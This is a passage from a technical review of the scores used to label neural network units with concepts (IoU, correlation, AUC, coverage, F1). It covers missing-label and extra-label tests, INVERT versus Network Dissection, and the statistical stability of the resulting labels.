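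Another approach starts from the concept and finds its range of activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes the mean and standard deviation of a unit's activations on examples of a concept, then assigns the concept a range around the mean. If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the range is 2.6 to 3.4 at one standard deviation each way and 2.2 to 3.8 at two. The researcher still has to choose the width. A wider range covers more examples of the concept but may include activations that are less specific to it.

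Researchers who want a single label can at least check how much it depends on the threshold by recomputing the scores at several quantiles, which requires no new annotations or training. This would show, for example, whether a unit's label stays "horse" from 0.0025 to 0.04 or changes to "brown" at 0.01.

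## The score compared with other measures of fit

A unit's label can change when a researcher changes the threshold or replaces IoU with another score. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores, including those used in 19 earlier studies. All 18 use the unit's activation on each item in the dataset and whether the concept is present in that item. The items in their experiments were whole images or pieces of text, so the comparison did not include pixel masks.

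In their example of a unit that is active only on pets, activation coverage doesn't rule out a label that is too broad, such as "animal", and concept coverage doesn't rule out one that is too narrow, such as "dog".

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues looked for these two failures in real units by altering the labels of each unit's correct concept in two ways, each of which should lower a sensible score. The *missing-labels test* removes the label from a random half of the items that have it, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* adds the label to random items until twice as many have it, which imitates a concept that is too broad.

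The researchers ran both tests in eight settings, including image classifiers, detectors of bird attributes and two language models. The table gives the share of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, and also for simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
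|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Activation coverage | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| Concept coverage | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

Only the first five of the 18 measures passed. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a dog, and a unit is active on exactly those 10. If five of those images lose their dog label, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the 9,990 images without dogs still count as correct. IoU doesn't count those images, so it falls to 0.5.

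The choice of images can also make a good score unreliable. Correlation passed on ordinary samples. But when the researchers took half of the sample from the unit's highest activations, a common way to save labelling work, correlation fell for only 60 per cent of units in the extra-labels test.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

### How firmly IoU passes

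How far IoU falls in these tests depends on the sizes of the two masks. Let A be the unit's active area, C the concept's area and S the area they share, so that IoU = S/(A + C − S). Removing half of the labels halves both C and S on average, and the score becomes approximately

S / (2A + C − S)

Doubling the labels adds area where the unit is mostly inactive, and the score becomes approximately

S / (A + 2C − S)

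IoU separates good labels from damaged ones best when the concept and the active area are similar in size. If the concept is much larger, the extra A in the first formula hardly matters. For the horse unit from the last section, with half of its active pixels on brown and the tight threshold of 0.005, deleting half of all the "brown" labels at random would lower the score for "brown" by only 5 per cent. The same is true of the extra C in the second formula if the concept is much smaller than the active area. Doubling the labels for a concept a tenth the size of the active area lowers the score by about 9 per cent.

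In the missing-labels test, IoU fell for 93.6 per cent of units on average, but for only 56.8 per cent of the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. That is not far above the 48.1 per cent for concept coverage. A very small active area would explain this, because IoU is then close to S/C, which is concept coverage.

### Units with a known concept

Training assigns each output unit of a classifier a known concept. Oikarinen and colleagues used these units to compare the scores more directly. They paired every unit with every concept, ranked the pairs by score, and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest. The measure is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one, and close to 0 for random guessing.

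| Units and labels | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, dataset labels | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet classes, automatic labels | 0.948 | 0.974 |
| ImageNet classes and superclasses, dataset labels | 0.876 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet classes and superclasses, automatic labels | 0.699 | 0.703 |
| Scenes, dataset labels | 0.964 | 0.969 |
| Scenes, automatic labels | 0.792 | 0.833 |
| Bird attributes, units of a trained network | 0.639 | 0.888 |
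| Bird attributes, linear probe | 0.279 | 0.468 |
| Next word, GPT-2 small | 0.957 | 0.992 |
| Next word, GPT-2 XL | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| **Average** | **0.814** | **0.877** |

F1 gives the same results as IoU because the two always rank pairs in the same order. Correlation does better than both in every row, but about 70 per cent of its total lead comes from the two rows for bird attributes.

Oikarinen and colleagues think correlation does better because it uses the activations themselves, whereas IoU first uses a threshold to turn them into ones and zeros. This discards information, and no single threshold suits every unit. The bird results fit this explanation. If the threshold makes every unit active on 10 per cent of the images, even a perfect detector of an attribute found in 40 per cent of them can't score above 0.25.

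But using the raw activations isn't enough. A score that subtracts a unit's average activation without the concept from its average activation with it reached only 0.695, well below IoU. Cosine similarity came second with 0.867, but it is seriously flawed because adding a constant to every activation changes it. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird units, which doesn't affect what the units distinguish, its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores stayed the same.

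The ranking also compares scores across units, which Network Dissection does only when it applies its cut-off. Network Dissection chooses a label by comparing concepts for one unit at a time, so some of the mistakes in this test would not produce a wrong label. Oikarinen and colleagues add that output units may differ systematically from the hidden units that researchers want to explain.

### Real superclasses

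Labeling random photographs as "beagle" only crudely imitates a broader concept such as "hound". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, on output-layer units of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. For each ImageNet class, they replaced the correct concept with its smallest superclass. For units that represented a superclass, they used its largest subclass.

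| Score | Falls for a random superset | Falls for a real superclass | Falls for a random subset | Falls for a real subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 100% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| Correlation | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Activation coverage | 0% | 0% | 96.3% | 92.9% |
| Concept coverage | 100% | 99.8% | 44.2% | 43.7% |

When a unit closely matches a narrow concept, that concept almost always gets a higher IoU than a broader one, so the claim that the broader concept always scores higher is false.

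In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, the output units of an object detector matched their true classes with an average IoU of 0.84. At that level, a broader label scores higher only if the unit is active on more than 46 per cent of the added area. Training keeps a "beagle" output low for other hounds, so the superclass adds almost only inactive images. This evidence doesn't settle whether IoU favours overly broad labels for hidden units, which match concepts poorly. For a hidden unit with an IoU of 0.05, a broader label scores higher if the unit is active on more than 4.8 per cent of the added area.

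Random extra labels are even easier to reject. Oikarinen and colleagues derive that extra labels raise IoU only if the ratio of active to inactive locations in the area they add is higher than the current IoU. When 0.5 per cent of locations are active, this ratio is at most about 0.005 for random labels, so adding them lowers any score above that. In the area added by going from "bed" to "bedroom", the ratio was 0.175, because a unit that responds to beds also tends to be active near them. The extra-labels test doesn't cover such associations, because its added labels are random.

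The main tests included hidden units from ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. But nobody knew the correct concepts for these units, so the researchers used whichever class or superclass had the highest IoU. If that concept was too broad, the test would still have counted it as correct. A better check would be to take a network with a known output for every pixel, reduce its maps to a 7 by 7 grid, and count how many object labels turned into scene labels.

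### INVERT and the case for AUC

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* proposes replacing IoU with AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Its method, INVERT, averages a neuron's activation map for each image into one number. AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept has a higher number than a random image without it. A neuron that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

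INVERT doesn't need a threshold or object outlines, only a list of what each image contains. It also provides a significance test, which the paper presents as an answer to the concern that a small IoU might be due to chance. However, the best match among more than a thousand concepts will often look significant unless the test corrects for the number of concepts tried.

The two scores produce very different labels. The paper applied both to units in the last two groups of layers of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using single concepts from ADE20K.

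| Group of layers | Label chosen by | Average AUC | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | AUC | 0.896 | 0.006 |
| Last | IoU | 0.837 | 0.058 |
| Second to last | AUC | 0.883 | 0.0007 |
| Second to last | IoU | 0.555 | 0.012 |

Labels chosen by IoU are also fairly good at separating images by average activation in the last group, but barely better than guessing in the group before it.

The paper's evidence that IoU picks the wrong concept comes from two units. For unit 269 in the last group, the concepts with high IoU include "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", while those with the highest AUC include "throne room", "apse" and "fur". According to the paper, the unit's four most activating images look much more like the concepts in the second list. For unit 205 in the second-to-last group, IoU selects "car" and AUC selects "ocean". Ocean images produce some of the unit's highest average activations,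 yet "ocean" has an IoU of exactly 0.

These examples show a real difference, but not that AUC is right. The paper ranks the images for unit 205 by average activation, which AUC also uses. Suppose the threshold for this unit is 5. In a photograph of the ocean, the unit might have the value 3 at all 196 grid locations. In a photograph of a street, it might have the value 10 at 20 locations and 0 elsewhere. The ocean has the higher average (3 against about 1), but only the street has active locations. A weak response across a whole image can therefore count more toward AUC than a strong response in one place, whereas IoU counts only the strong response.

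"Car" is also a weak label for unit 205. The best IoUs in that group of layers average 0.012 and vary little, so the unit's IoU is almost certainly below 0.04, Network Dissection's cut-off for counting it as a car detector.

### Which concepts AUC prefers

Oikarinen and colleagues tested two versions of AUC. The version INVERT uses fell for 99.99 per cent of units in the extra-labels test but for only 52.8 per cent in the missing-labels test, so it is biased towards concepts that are too narrow. The other version swaps the roles of unit and concept and is biased towards concepts that are too broad. It fell for 95.0 per cent of units in the missing-labels test and 59.2 per cent in the extra-labels test.

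The example of ten dogs in 10,000 images shows why INVERT's version fails. When five of the dogs lose their label, they are counted with the 9,990 other unlabelled images. The five dogs that are still labelled rank above nearly all of these, so AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975.

In the INVERT paper's tests on four networks trained on ImageNet, the label with the highest AUC was typically a single class, which covers 0.1 per cent of the images. INVERT therefore lets the user set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. For unit 88 of a ResNet-18, a low minimum gave the label "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. Raising the minimum to 1 per cent changed the label to public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82. AUC requires no activation threshold, but the user has to choose how broad the label should be.

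INVERT's best quantitative result comes from output units. It found the correct ImageNet class for 73 to 87 per cent of the units in three classifiers, while Network Dissection found it for 19 to 20 per cent. But the test was hard for Network Dissection, which compares areas, because each output is one number for the whole image and the concept masks were filled rectangles around the objects.

A threshold of 0.5 per cent also marks 100 of the 20,000 images as active, five times as many as an average class contains. Suppose a unit's 100 active images include all 20 of its own class, whose rectangles fill 30 per cent of each picture. The IoU for that class is 6/100, or 0.06. If the 100 images also include 10 of the 20 images of a related class, whose rectangles fill 80 per cent of each picture, the related class has a higher IoU of 8/108, or 0.07.

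Other results suggest that this set-up caused much of the gap. When the masks were accurate, Network Dissection identified about 95 per cent of the units in each of two segmentation networks, and INVERT identified 99 and 95 per cent. In the comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, where both scores used labels for whole images, IoU averaged 0.814 and INVERT's AUC averaged 0.757.

### Detection accuracy and activation coverage

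Detection accuracy, which Makinwa and colleagues proposed for judging formulas, was not among the 18 scores. It resembles concept coverage but counts images instead of pixels, so the two tests should affect it in the same way. If a random half of the dog images lose their label, the unit still overlaps the dog in about the same share of the images that keep it, so the score doesn't fall on average. If random images gain the label, the score falls because the unit is inactive in most of them.

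Detection accuracy thus leans towards narrow concepts, which is another reason not to treat it as evidence against long formulas.

Activation coverage has the opposite problem. Adding a concept with OR can never lower it, so a search that maximised it would add the largest concepts available. In Broden these are colours. Every pixel has one, so a formula that joined all eleven with OR would score 1 for every unit. Activation coverage can favour colours even among single concepts. At the tight threshold, more of the horse unit's active pixels are brown than lie on horses, so "brown" scores highest on activation coverage, while "horse" scores highest on IoU.

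Activation coverage is still popular because people only have to label the images that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues note that most studies with human raters measure it or something close to it.

F1, the harmonic mean of the two coverages, passes both the missing-labels test and the extra-labels test, although each coverage fails one of them. Oikarinen and colleagues also combined other pairs of scores and found that a score that fails on missing labels usually passes when combined with one that fails on extra labels. By this reasoning, detection accuracy would be safer combined with activation coverage than alone.

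### Bed or bedroom under other scores

The table applies other scores to the invented unit whose IoU was higher for "bedroom" than for "bed". It uses the same binary masks for every score and counts ties as half in the AUC.

| Score | "Bed" | "Bedroom" | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.083 | 0.157 | bedroom |
| Correlation | 0.18 | 0.38 | bedroom |
| Activation coverage | 10% | 95% | bedroom |
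| Concept coverage | 33% | 16% | bed |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 0.66 | 0.58 | bed |

The ratio of the "bedroom" score to the "bed" score is slightly larger for correlation than for IoU. Correlation subtracts the overlap expected by chance across the whole dataset, which is tiny, whereas ImRoU subtracts the overlap expected by chance within each image. If the unit responded more strongly to beds than to the rest of the room, using raw activations instead of binary masks would raise the correlation for "bed" relative to "bedroom".

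Both scores that select "bed" fail the missing-labels test, so they might just as easily select "pillow" for a unit that responds to whole beds. Replacing IoU with correlation should help where a single threshold fits badly, but it doesn't remove the bias toward scenes.

### How many images a score needs

Any score from a limited set of photographs is an estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far it can be from the score on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. Their bound for IoU is

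error ≤ √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

Here k is the number of candidate concepts, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails for at least one of them. The union contains n inputs, those where the unit is active or the concept is present, so adding photographs with neither does not change the bound.

The number of concepts has little effect on the bound, because it appears inside a logarithm. Doubling a list of 1,197 concepts widens the bound by only 3 per cent. The size of the union matters much more. If a unit is active in 317 of Broden's images and a concept appears in 491, the union has at most 808 images. With a risk of 5 per cent, the error could then be as large as 0.08, which is twice the detector cut-off. Reducing it to 0.01 would require a union of about 54,000 images.

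Counting pixels instead of images would make n very large and the bound very small. But the proof assumes independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent. The bound also covers the worst case, so typical errors are smaller.

Yan and colleagues simulated a unit that is active on 5 per cent of inputs and a concept present in only 0.1 per cent. Their estimates of IoU and activation coverage were much more accurate than those of AUC and concept coverage. Concept coverage uses only the few inputs with the concept, whereas the union for IoU includes every input on which the unit is active.

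### Resampling the images

Yan and colleagues also measured how often a label depends on the particular images in the dataset. They drew 100 new datasets of the same size at random from Broden, so that some images appeared several times and others not at all. They then ran Network Dissection on each dataset and recorded the winning concept.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
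| Share of runs that gave the most common label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Labels needed to cover 90 per cent of runs | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The figures are averages over units. In ResNet-50, a unit got a label other than its usual one in about one run in five. In ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, this happened in nearly three out of four runs, so a single run is weak evidence of which concept fits best. CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses a model of images and text instead of annotated masks, was less stable on the first two networks (66.9 and 51.2 per cent) but more stable on ConvNeXt-Base (53.7 per cent).

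Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead of one. Their procedure adds labels, from most to least frequent, until the set accounts for, for example, 95 of the 100 runs. They also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The limit holds if that concept is on the list and its true score is higher than every other concept's by a fixed margin.

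That margin can be hard to meet. The scores of the two formulas for unit 39 of ResNet-18, one about bedding and the other about pillows and pools, differed by 0.003. For the bound to separate two such scores with a risk of 5 per cent, the union would have to contain about 2.4 million independent images, but Broden has 63,305 in total. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same photographs. The set is therefore more useful as a list of serious candidates than as a guarantee.

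Resampling can't reveal a bias that all the new datasets share. If Broden has ten times as many lamps as kettles, each new dataset will have roughly the same ratio, and a unit that responds equally to both will be labeled a lamp detector nearly every time. A label such as "brown", which has tens of thousands of images, could be among the most stable.
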